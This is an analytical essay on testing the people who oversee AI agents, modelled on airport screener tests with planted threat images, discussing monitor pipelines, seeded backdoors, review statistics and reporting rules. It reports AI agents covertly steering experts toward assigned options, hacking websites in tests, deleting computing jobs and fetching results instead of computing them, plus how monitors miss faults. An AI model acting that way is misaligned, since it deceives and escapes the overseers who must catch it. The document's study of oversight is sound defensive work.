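Screeners who fail should be retrained and retested before any penalty. Suppose an airport penalizes a screener only for scoring below 80% in two successive periods of 100 tests each. A screener with a true hit rate of 85% would fail both about 0.4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 75% about 72% of the time. The rule would miss some weak screeners, but very few competent ones would lose pay or their job. These figures assume that retraining has no effect and that the two results are independent. If a screener is tested with an unusually hard image library in both periods,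 the second failure is weaker evidence of poor performance than the calculation implies.

An appeal is only useful if the screener can see the evidence. At the Italian airport, screeners photographed their monitors and kept their own tallies. A better system would show them the stored image, time and login for every miss. Whoever decides the appeal could then remove results for harmless objects or for tests that somebody else took. If the penalty is serious, that person should be independent of the employer.

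Team-level reports expose individuals less and address the objection about blame, especially if they show hit rates beside staffing levels, queue lengths and machine types. But they can't entirely replace individual scores. In a team of 20 where 19 people catch 90% of test images and one catches 60%, the average is 88.5%, which wouldn't raise concern. A sensible compromise is to give named scores only to the screener and the person responsible for training, unless a low score persists after retraining.

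### What remains

Even with all these safeguards, a screener cannot refuse the tests and keep working at the machine. This is a real limit on consent, though many jobs that affect public safety have similar conditions. The tests also have to be unpredictable, so some of the stress will probably remain.

Even with fair procedures, some conscientious screeners will lose screening work because they still miss too many threats after good training and plenty of tests. Moving them to another position may reduce their income or status. The case for moving them depends on how well the test reflects the detection of real threats, so an employer should look at other evidence before making the move permanent.

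Secrecy is harder to reconcile with fairness. A screener needs to know the TSA's secret target score to argue that it is unreasonable, but telling every screener would increase the risk of a leak. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine the target, the image library and the error rates on the screeners' behalf, but the screeners would have to trust a judgement they could not check.

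## Are the people who oversee AI tested in this way?

AI companies do not appear to test their human reviewers the way airports test screeners. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) is a report from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It examines how the leading companies check the work of their AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. The report points to tests of the software that monitors the agents, but reports finding no published test of the people who review what that software flags. It proposes planting faults in the agents' work to see who notices, and cites airport TIP as a precedent.

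An AI overseer is a person who reviews an AI system's actions or outputs to catch faults. As in baggage screening, most of the material is harmless and serious faults, such as a hidden backdoor in code, are rare. In both jobs, a record of approvals shows very little about how well someone detects problems. Suppose two engineers each check 2,000 code changes written by AI, 20 of which contain a serious flaw. One engineer rejects exactly those 20, while the other rejects 20 at random and most likely catches none of the flaws. Both have approved 99% of the changes, and their records look the same until one of the flaws does visible damage.

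An absence of alarms can be just as misleading. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a document from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example. For almost a year, about 50,000 outside contractors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged, so the log would have been empty whether or not anyone was misusing the models. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This was a software failure, but a reviewer who never raises an alarm leaves the same kind of record.

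The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's claim that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. The company noticed three incidents in which its models hacked real websites during tests only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

The comparison with baggage screening has limits. A screener decides about a bag in seconds, while the record of one agent's task can contain hundreds of steps. There is little dispute about whether an object is a gun, but two competent engineers may disagree about whether a piece of code is flawed. The AI company has one advantage, because it can store everything an agent does and check it again a year later, whereas screeners can't go back and search a passenger who has left the checkpoint with a knife.

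### How much do people review?

Very little of the agents' work reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 records a week, or between one in a million and one in two million of the total. OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' records went to human review.

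Anthropic gave the same figure of about 50 a week in an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and explained how it filters the material. Two AI monitors read the agents' records and flag suspicious ones, and a second automated stage removes common kinds of false alarm. For one monitor, this stage discards 95% of the flags, an AI system summarises the rest, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher.

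The estimates of Pistillo and colleagues cover safety review of flagged records on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so they don't measure the share of AI work that any human looks at. According to Anthropic, its staff also usually review what Mythos Preview produces for them, because they know that it sometimes writes vulnerable code or overstates research results. Nobody has published how thorough that everyday checking is. Anthropic has warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and by November 2026 its AI was writing more than 90% of the code the company adopted.

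An engineer who reads every change an agent proposes is like a cabin baggage screener, who sees a long stream of ordinary bags. A safety researcher who reads only flagged records is more like the screeners in the American trial of the CTX 5000, who looked only at suitcases that had already set off the machine's alarm. Faults should be much more common in what the researcher reads, so the tendency to miss rare targets probably affects the engineer more. But the researcher will almost certainly never see a fault that the monitors miss.

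### What have the companies tested?

Companies have begun to test the automated part of this process with planted faults. Apollo Research has run such tests on two automated systems that review agents' actions, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Its staff inserted misbehaviour of varying severity into real records of agents' work and measured how much the monitors missed.

Anthropic ran a small test that stopped just short of human review. It took five records of an agent misbehaving, which staff had made in an exercise, and mixed them into a day of ordinary traffic. The second automated stage passed four of them on to the researchers. With only five cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 38% to 96%. The test also does not show whether a researcher who opened the four files would have recognised them as serious.

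According to the same assessment, Anthropic did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch a misbehaving model. The company expected them to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones, where the evidence is ambiguous. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement in the August risk report, four months later, that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. They add that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

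These statements support the finding that no such test has been published, but the companies may have run tests that they did not publish, and the word "extensive" does not rule out a small one. The finding by Pistillo and colleagues also covers only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, not the hospitals, banks or government offices where people check the output of AI systems.

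Apollo Research has an interest here, because it already tests monitors for these companies and recommends that outsiders examine what companies report. That is a reason to check its claims, but the company's own documents support this one.

### Two tests with planted faults

Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures that rely on seeded flaws, which are known faults that testers deliberately place in the material under review, such as a backdoor in a code change. The first measure is the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Testers would place these flaws across all the agents' activity, including the parts that the monitors don't cover.

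The measure describes the whole chain, so it can help a government find out whether a dangerous fault would get through, but it is much less useful for judging the people in the chain. Suppose the monitors read 90% of the agents' records and flag 80% of the flaws in them, the second stage passes on 80% of those, and the reviewers recognise 90% of the flaws they see. Of 100 seeded flaws, about 58 would reach a reviewer and about 52 would be caught, for a miss rate of 48%.

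If the reviewers became careless and recognised only 60%, the overall miss rate would rise to 65%. It would also rise to 65% if the reviewers stayed as good as before but the monitors flagged 53% of the flaws instead of 80%. Pistillo and colleagues want the measure to concentrate on human reviewers, but the overall miss rate doesn't separate the reviewers' misses from the monitors'. The company would also have to record how far each flaw got, and calculate the reviewers' hit rate from only the flaws they saw.

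Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the incidents never reached reviewers, probably because the second stage screened for other kinds of danger. Counting them as reviewer failures would be as unfair as blaming a screener for a bag that went around the X-ray machine.

Pistillo and colleagues describe people as the last line of defence against what the monitors miss. But a reviewer who reads only flagged records can hardly catch something that was never flagged. The people who might catch an unflagged backdoor are the engineers who read the code for other reasons, so a test of that defence would have to include them.

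The second measure concerns decisions instead of records. Some choices are too consequential for a company to leave to an AI agent, such as starting a very large training run or relaxing the monitoring of other agents. An agent may still prepare the proposal that a human approves. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring what share of them people override. A low share would suggest that people are approving whatever the agents propose.

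They cite a 2026 trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic, as a reason for concern. It studied how AI agents influence experts' judgement about research. Each agent had a secret assignment to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time.

How alarming this is depends on what the experts would have chosen without the agent. If two options were equally attractive, for instance, half of the people who ignored the agent would pick its favourite by chance, so an overall rate of 86% would mean that about 72% had followed it. If the agent's favourite was often the better option, the rate could be just as high with far fewer people following the agent. Agreeing with the agent is also a mistake only when the agent is wrong. The trial is therefore good evidence that agents can steer experts, but weaker evidence that experts would approve a seriously flawed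 proposal.

### The missing false alarms

Both measures count only the planted faults, so, like a cabin screener's hit rate, they favour people who object to everything.

Signal detection theory applies to this work with little change. The evidence is how suspicious a proposal or a piece of code looks, and the criterion is how suspicious it must look before the reviewer objects. Suppose one reviewer overrides 80% of flawed proposals and 5% of sound ones, while a second reviewer overrides 90% and 40%. The second reviewer is better by the measure that Pistillo and colleagues propose, but has a d′ of only about 1.5, against 2.5 for the first. If the evidence varies more among flawed proposals than among sound ones, with a slope of 0.5, the first reviewer still scores higher, with a d_a of about 2.1 against 1.8.

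At an AI company, most of the pressure on reviewers is probably towards a strict criterion. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Each needless objection adds to the wait, while a missed flaw may cause no trouble for months. People also object less readily when faults are rare, as happens in baggage search. A low override rate could therefore reflect reluctance to stop the work, even among reviewers who notice the flaws.

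AI companies have one advantage over a cabin checkpoint in measuring false alarms, because they can send any output a reviewer rejected to a second expert to check whether the objection was justified. The expert may also be wrong, but this check is better than the count of unexplained alarms that many airports have to use.

### Speed

The third measure in the report, time-to-review-and-patch, involves no planted faults. It adds up the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for another two and a half hours, during which the agent could have done a great deal.

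A sudden rise in the delay could also be a sign that reviewers can't keep up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to get through them. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company would speed up in an emergency. But reviewers who hurry are likely to miss more, so a company could shorten the delay while weakening its oversight. The delay therefore means little unless the company also reports a hit rate.

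### Measuring oversight without planted faults

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which appeared eight months before the Apollo report, proposes a broader set of measures. Its 14 metrics track how much AI research AI systems do themselves and the consequences. One concern is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

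AI could widen or narrow this gap. If agents make fewer mistakes than people, their work needs less checking, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. But agents produce far more material than people can read, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger, but they propose metrics to find out.

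The metric closest to TIP comes from a red-teaming experiment. An AI system is told to sabotage research, for example by inserting backdoors or manipulating test results, and the company counts how many of the attempts its oversight catches. For safety, this would happen in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the company's systems. Chan and colleagues point out that the result measures the ability to catch sabotage, not how much oversight takes place in practice.

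The difference is the same as between a screener's annual examination and a test image during a shift. People in a sealed-off exercise probably know that there is a fault and that they are supposed to find it. On a busy afternoon, the same people might approve a change after reading the first ten lines. Only a fault planted covertly in ordinary work would reveal this. Pistillo and colleagues' proposal to place flaws across all agent activity comes closer to such a test, although they also write about controlled tests. They note that even covert tests may exaggerate how well reviewers detect flaws, because people review differently when they suspect a test.

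Chan and colleagues also suggest looking back at real faults. A company would take a random sample of code changes, data analyses and other outputs, and record what kind of human review each one had, which defects came to light, how serious they were, and whether someone found them during the review or later. Because the faults are real, this avoids the problem of tests that look artificial.

But the company can count only the defects that somebody eventually finds, so weak later checks inflate the reviewers' measured hit rate. Suppose 100 defects exist and reviewers catch 60. If later checks find 20 of the other 40, the measured rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If they find only 5, it is 60 out of 65, or 92%. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make this problem worse as AI writes more of the code.

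Comparing outputs by how much review they had is also risky. Teams presumably look hardest at the code that worries them most, so the most reviewed code could contain the most defects even if the review works well. A planted flaw avoids both problems, because the tester knows it is there and can choose at random who gets it.

The table sets these measures beside two of the simpler ones that Chan and colleagues propose.

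| Measure | Proposed by | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeded flaws** | Pistillo and colleagues | Planted flaws that pass both monitors and people | Whether the software or a person missed them |
| **Flawed proposals** | Pistillo and colleagues | Planted bad proposals that people override | How often people override good ones |
| **Time to review and fix** | Pistillo and colleagues | Delay between an agent's action and a remedy | Faults that nobody flags |
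| **Red-teaming experiments** | Chan and colleagues | Sabotage attempts caught in a sandbox | How careful people are in ordinary work |
| **Retrospectives** | Chan and colleagues | Real defects found during and after review | Defects that nobody finds |
| **Survey on major decisions** | Chan and colleagues | How staff describe AI's part in a decision | Whether the decision was right |
| **Researchers' time** | Chan and colleagues | Hours spent reviewing AI output | Whether the reviewing catches anything |

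The easiest measures are the least informative about detection. Chan and colleagues advise companies that want to track oversight to start with the survey, the record of researchers' time and a list of what agents may do without permission. They consider retrospectives the most laborious option and don't include red-teaming experiments in their recommendations. Their order is reasonable for a company with no data yet, but a company could follow it for years without learning whether its reviewers would recognise a backdoor.

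Both groups of researchers want these measures to inform companies and governments about a whole system of oversight, not to score individuals. A company can therefore combine results from many reviewers into one figure, which requires far fewer planted faults than judging each person would.

### How good are the precedents?

Pistillo and colleagues write that American regulators already require comparable tests in other risky fields, citing airports and clinical laboratories. Both comparisons are useful, but neither matches the proposal exactly.

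For airports, they cite the section of the U.S. Code on operational testing, which does not mention TIP and fits role-player tests better.

Clinical laboratories must test samples from an outside programme that does not disclose the known results, and they face sanctions if they do badly. The regulations require them to handle these samples like patients' samples, with the same staff and methods. However, staff usually know which samples are tests because the samples come from the programme. A laboratory could therefore break the rule and give them extra care, and its score would then reflect its best work. For most kinds of analysis, the programme also scores the laboratory as a whole, not the individual technician.

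The same regulations contain a closer parallel, which the Apollo report does not mention. People who examine cervical smears look for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones, and most smears are harmless. Each examiner must take an individual test every year, starting with a set of ten slides, and score at least 90%. Those who fail take a second test. If they fail again, they need further training, and colleagues must re-examine their slides until they are retested. If they fail a third time, they must stop examining smears until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed a test.

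This is an example of a law that requires individual reviewers to be tested on cases with known answers. The gradual consequences are sensible because a single result from ten slides is unreliable. If every slide counted equally, someone who reads 90% of slides correctly would still score below nine out of ten about 26% of the time. But the test is announced, so it cannot measure how carefully someone reads slides during routine work, such as at the end of the week.

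### What does the law ask of AI overseers?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

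The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign their oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors these people must catch, or require anyone to test them with known errors. A company could satisfy the wording with a clear display, a stop button and a training course, and still not know whether its overseers notice wrong outputs. Adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee that errors are noticed, because both may trust the machine, or each may rely on the other to be careful. The high-risk rules also apply mainly to uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and not to agents that write code inside an AI company.

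In the United States, California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks or similar reports. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific information about how much research and review companies have given to AI. In November 2026, a California state agency recommended that companies report how automated their research tasks are. Those reports would show how much work AI agents do, but not how well people check it.

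Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would write a reporting standard, with their measures as a starting point. Companies could report to the government confidentially. Some secrecy makes sense because, as Chan and colleagues note, detailed results could reveal which kinds of sabotage go undetected. They consider an overall detection rate less sensitive, but expect that the companies that choose to share their results might be those with good ones.

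A compulsory figure would prevent that selection, but the company that plants the flaws could still lower its miss rate by making them obvious. At American airports, pass rates were higher when local officials ran the tests than when outsiders did. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend that independent assessors or government officials examine what the companies report. These reviewers would need better access than assessors have had so far. The research organisation METR carried out what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, at Anthropic, but most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version.

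## What would a fair test of AI overseers require?

There seems to be no published test of the people who review AI agents' work, so anyone designing one has to reason largely from baggage screening. The first obstacle is the small number of tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's human reviewers read about 50 transcripts (records of agents' work) a week, which is about 1,300 in half a year. If 2.9% of those were tests, as at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, there would be about 38 tests.

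At that airport, a screener's score needed an average of 214 tests to reach a reliability of 0.8. The table applies this figure to AI reviewers, assuming the larger numbers of tests are added to the 1,300 real transcripts. The team of five is only an example.

| Design | Tests in half a year | Share of all transcripts reviewed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer, airport test rate** | 38 | 3% | Reliability about 0.4 |
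| **Five reviewers, airport test rate** | 38 (about 8 each) | 3% | Reliability about 0.1 each |
| **One reviewer, reliable score** | 214 | 14% | Reliability 0.8 |
| **Five reviewers, reliable score for each** | 1,070 | 45% | Reliability 0.8 each |
| **One score for the whole team** | 100 | 7% | About 8 points either side |

Scoring five reviewers reliably would require nearly half of what they read to be fake. That would be expensive and would distort the measurement, because searchers raise the alarm more readily when targets are common. The reviewers would probably catch more faults during the test than in ordinary work.

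Reading time makes the problem worse. At ten seconds each, a screener could get through 214 test images in about 36 minutes. If an AI reviewer needed half an hour per transcript, 214 tests would take 107 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks every half-year. The half-hour is an assumption, and short summaries would take less time, but even a few minutes per test would be too long to copy the airport system.

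### Why 214 is only a rough guide

The number of tests each reviewer needs depends on how much reviewers differ and how hard the tests are, and both could be very different at an AI company than in security screening. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between them. Under classical test theory, each reviewer then needs about 250 tests for a reliability of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 10 points, 60 tests are enough. If the faults are so obvious that the average is 95% and the standard deviation is only 2 points, each reviewer needs about 470.

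A small team has too few people to find out which of these cases applies to it. Researchers estimate reliability from a correlation across people, and the airport study had hundreds of them. With five reviewers, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, which is too wide to distinguish high reliability from none.

An AI company mainly needs to know how many serious faults its reviewers would miss overall. How those reviewers rank against one another matters much less.

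### Scoring the team

The practical alternative is to pool everyone's tests into one team score. If a team catches 80 of 100 planted faults, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, the same as for a single screener with the same result. That margin is small enough to distinguish a team that catches most faults from one that catches half.

A half-year of 100 tests is less useful for following a team over time. If the true rate fell from 80% to 70%, comparing two such half-years would have only about a 37% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The company would need about 290 tests per half-year for an 80% chance. With only 100, it would do better to wait for a full year of results before concluding that review has improved or worsened.

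A pooled score can also hide a weak reviewer, as it can a weak screener. The company could give some of the planted transcripts to every reviewer separately, so that they all face the same difficulty, as checked baggage screeners do with whole-bag images. Twenty shared tests would not justify penalizing anyone, but they could show who might benefit from more training.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends a team measure of this sort in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. "Offline" means that the review happens after the agent has acted. The measure uses synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. GovAI asks companies to report what share of these attacks the automated stages pass on to human reviewers, and what share of those the reviewers escalate as serious concerns.

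Reporting GovAI's two figures separately means that reviewers are scored only on the attacks that reached them, whereas the overall miss rate that Apollo Research proposes also counts attacks they never saw. But both of GovAI's figures count only attacks, so a team could score well by escalating everything.

### Where to put the tests

A company that wants to score its reviewers has to put most tests directly into their queue, because faults planted at random in the agents' work would rarely get there. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor reads 0.2% of one category of internal traffic. At that rate, a company would have to plant about 50,000 faults for 100 to reach a reviewer, even if every later stage worked perfectly.

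Test cases added directly to the review queue still need the usual flag and AI summary, so that they look as if they had come through the monitors. Sometimes the summary will leave out the evidence, and a reviewer who clears the case will have missed the fault because of that omission. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes the general point that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. A fair test would therefore record what the reviewer could see and how much time they had.

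Like a test image, a planted transcript can show whether a reviewer recognises a problem, but a company would need a separate exercise to test whether its staff can stop an agent in time.

### Faults without a standard library

There is no standard catalogue of faults in AI work like an airport's image library. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that could not run the code to produce its results tables and downloaded them from the internet instead. One reviewer might call that cheating and another might call it a reasonable workaround, depending on what the task allowed.

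Intent is even harder to judge. The blog ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August risk report in which an agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. If Anthropic cannot determine the agent's intent after an investigation, a test should not require a reviewer to do so from a transcript.

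A fairer test would score the simpler decision of whether the case needs escalating. Several experts could independently judge each planted fault beforehand, and the company could score only the faults they agree on. The reviewer should also have to point to the faulty step, since someone who escalates a transcript for an unrelated reason has not found the fault. These suggestions are inferences from how researchers test screeners, who in some experiments must mark where the threat is.

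Requiring experts to agree on each fault can make the test too easy, because they agree most easily about obvious faults. High scores on an easy test are little evidence that a reviewer would catch subtle sabotage. GovAI makes a related criticism of OpenAI, which reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged on their own. That result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A company could keep the disputed faults as training material and report separately how often reviewers escalate them, without treating either answer as wrong.

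The test library would also go out of date quickly. New models may make new kinds of mistakes, and a reviewer may miss these despite being excellent at spotting the older kinds. Replacing tests regularly helps, but it makes scores hard to compare over time, because a fall could mean worse reviewing or harder tests. The company could keep about a third of the tests from one period to the next, give them to reviewers who have not seen them, and compare results on those tests.

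Creating variants of the same fault is an easy way to enlarge a library, but each variant adds less information than a new fault would. The benchmark study, which tested an automated scanner rather than people, aimed for up to three versions of each violation in each benchmark. Suppose a company builds 100 tests from about 33 faults, and results on versions of the same fault correlate at 0.5. The 100 tests then provide only about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to 11.

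### When reviewers recognise the tests

Reviewers who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, which could be a bigger problem at an AI company than at an airport. The people who read Anthropic's flagged transcripts are AI control researchers, according to ai.rud.is. Such researchers study how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and planting synthetic attacks is one of their standard methods. Some of the reviewers may therefore know what such an attack looks like, or may have written one.

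Two rules from the benchmark study help make tests realistic. When its researchers used hidden instructions to make an agent misbehave, they removed those instructions from the transcript shown to the scanner. They also avoided changes that would turn the original task into a different one. Both rules should apply to tests of human reviewers, who would otherwise notice an odd instruction or a task that nobody at the company would set.

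A company can check whether the rules have worked by asking reviewers, after each decision, to rate how likely the transcript was to be a test. If they rate planted transcripts no higher than real ones, recognizing tests is probably not inflating the score. Because the question reminds reviewers that tests exist, the company could ask it only during occasional trial periods.

### Harmless transcripts

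A fair score also requires harmless cases, which AI companies can get more easily than airports can. They can take flagged transcripts that a thorough investigation has cleared and put them back in the queue for a reviewer who has not seen them. These transcripts are real, so they won't look artificial.

Suppose a team escalates 80 of 100 faulty transcripts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Its d′ is about 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.7 to 2.6. If the team escalates more of both kinds in the next period, it may only have become more cautious. Including harmless transcripts doubles the reading, though. At half an hour each, the 200 transcripts would take 100 hours, or 20 hours for each of five people. It would take less time to have a second expert recheck a random sample of the team's ordinary decisions, including cases the team cleared.

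### Keeping planted faults out of real systems

Testing an AI overseer with a planted transcript is almost as safe as showing a screener a fake image of a bomb, because the events in the transcript never happened. Planting a backdoor in a real code change is much more dangerous, because a reviewer who misses it may approve the change, and the company would then have added a backdoor to its own software.

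The sandbox that Chan and colleagues propose for sabotage tests would prevent this but make the test somewhat less realistic. A compromise, inferred from the airport procedure, is to show the reviewer a copy of the change that looks normal but cannot enter the company's code, whatever the reviewer decides. The fault should be a harmless stand-in for a real one. Other AI agents should not have access to the copy, because they might build on it before anyone removes it.

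After the reviewer decides, the tester would remove the planted fault and someone would review the genuine part of the change again. The reviewer may have stopped reading after finding the planted fault, and the rest of the change could contain a real one.

The company should take the same care with its records. A planted transcript that stays in the files could later be counted as a real incident, reported to a regulator or used to train a new monitor. The tester should keep a protected list of every planted item, and staff should delete only items that match it exactly, because mistaking a real incident for a test and deleting it would be far worse than leaving a fake one in the files.

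A test setting that exempts planted items from normal handling could have side effects. One such setting at Anthropic turned off logging along with the biology filters. Engineers should therefore check that real transcripts alongside a planted one still go through every stage.

Reviewers also need to know quickly that a case was a test. Otherwise their colleagues may shut down real work over an invented attack. The system could display a message as soon as it logs the reviewer's decision, much as TIP does. But staff must treat every escalated case as real until the message appears, and must never delay their response to wait for it.

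### Who should run the tests?

The reviewers' own team should not write the tests, since its members would recognise them. Managers whose results depend on a good score should not write them either.

Outside testers would need access to confidential systems, but companies have granted this before. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of the research organisation METR spent three weeks in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones. That work tested the monitoring pipeline, but an outsider could write planted transcripts to test the human reviewers under similar terms. The company's own security staff would still have to remove the planted material, because they know where it could spread.

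As with screeners, individual results should go only to the reviewer and the person responsible for training, while managers, directors and governments use the pooled score. In a very small team, pooling gives little privacy. With two reviewers, each can work out the other's result from the pooled score and their own, and if one person leaves a team of three, the change in the score may reveal that person's result. The company could report only yearly figures for such teams.

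### Do the screeners' objections apply?

Some of them are weaker for safety researchers. A researcher who helps design a company's oversight can discuss the tests with colleagues beforehand, and is probably better able to refuse them than a screener is. Pooling scores also removes most of the risk that someone loses pay because of bad luck.

Retaliation is a greater worry here than at an airport, because escalating a case may delay an important project, while stopping a bag delays one passenger. A company that found a reviewer inconvenient could use a few false alarms to justify replacing them. Managers of the projects under review should therefore not see individual reviewers' scores.

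Privacy concerns also grow if a company measures more than reviewers' decisions. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time, and they list privacy as an unsolved problem. Reading times would help explain why reviewers miss faults, and a team average would also help explain this without putting slow, careful readers under pressure.

### Labellers, moderators and contractors

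Data labelling companies, which pay people to sort images or rate answers for AI training, commonly mix in questions with known answers, often called gold questions, and stop using people who get too many wrong. This shows that covert checks on reviewers are practical on a large scale. It is weak evidence that they would measure an AI overseer well, because most labelling involves short tasks and common categories, while an overseer has to find a rare fault in a long transcript.

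Contractors do enough work to be scored individually. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 contractors used Anthropic's models without biology filters and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. If every exchange were a task that could serve as a test, a test rate of 2.9% would give each person about 77 tests, and a rate of 8% would give roughly the 214 that screeners needed.

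Most of these exchanges would not be suitable, however, because the vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Gold questions work for ratings because they have an answer key, which open-ended conversations lack.

The screeners' objections probably apply most strongly to contractors. A contractor who fails too many gold questions may stop receiving work and have no manager to ask why. If the answer key is wrong, the most careful contractors may be the ones who fail. Outside vendors vetted the contractors on Anthropic's platforms, and where a vendor also handles the scores, perhaps neither company will feel responsible for appeals. The company that sets the test should let contractors see the questions they failed and challenge the key, and it should test them as many times before dropping them as it would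 its own staff.

Planted tests can also harm content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts, because every planted video of real violence is one more they have to watch. This problem hardly arises at an airport, where looking at an X-ray image of a fake bomb does a screener no harm. Moderation companies can instead have a second moderator recheck a sample of past decisions, although that person then has to see the material. Where planted tests are necessary, companies could use milder posts that still clearly break the rules and count them towards the moderator's daily limit.
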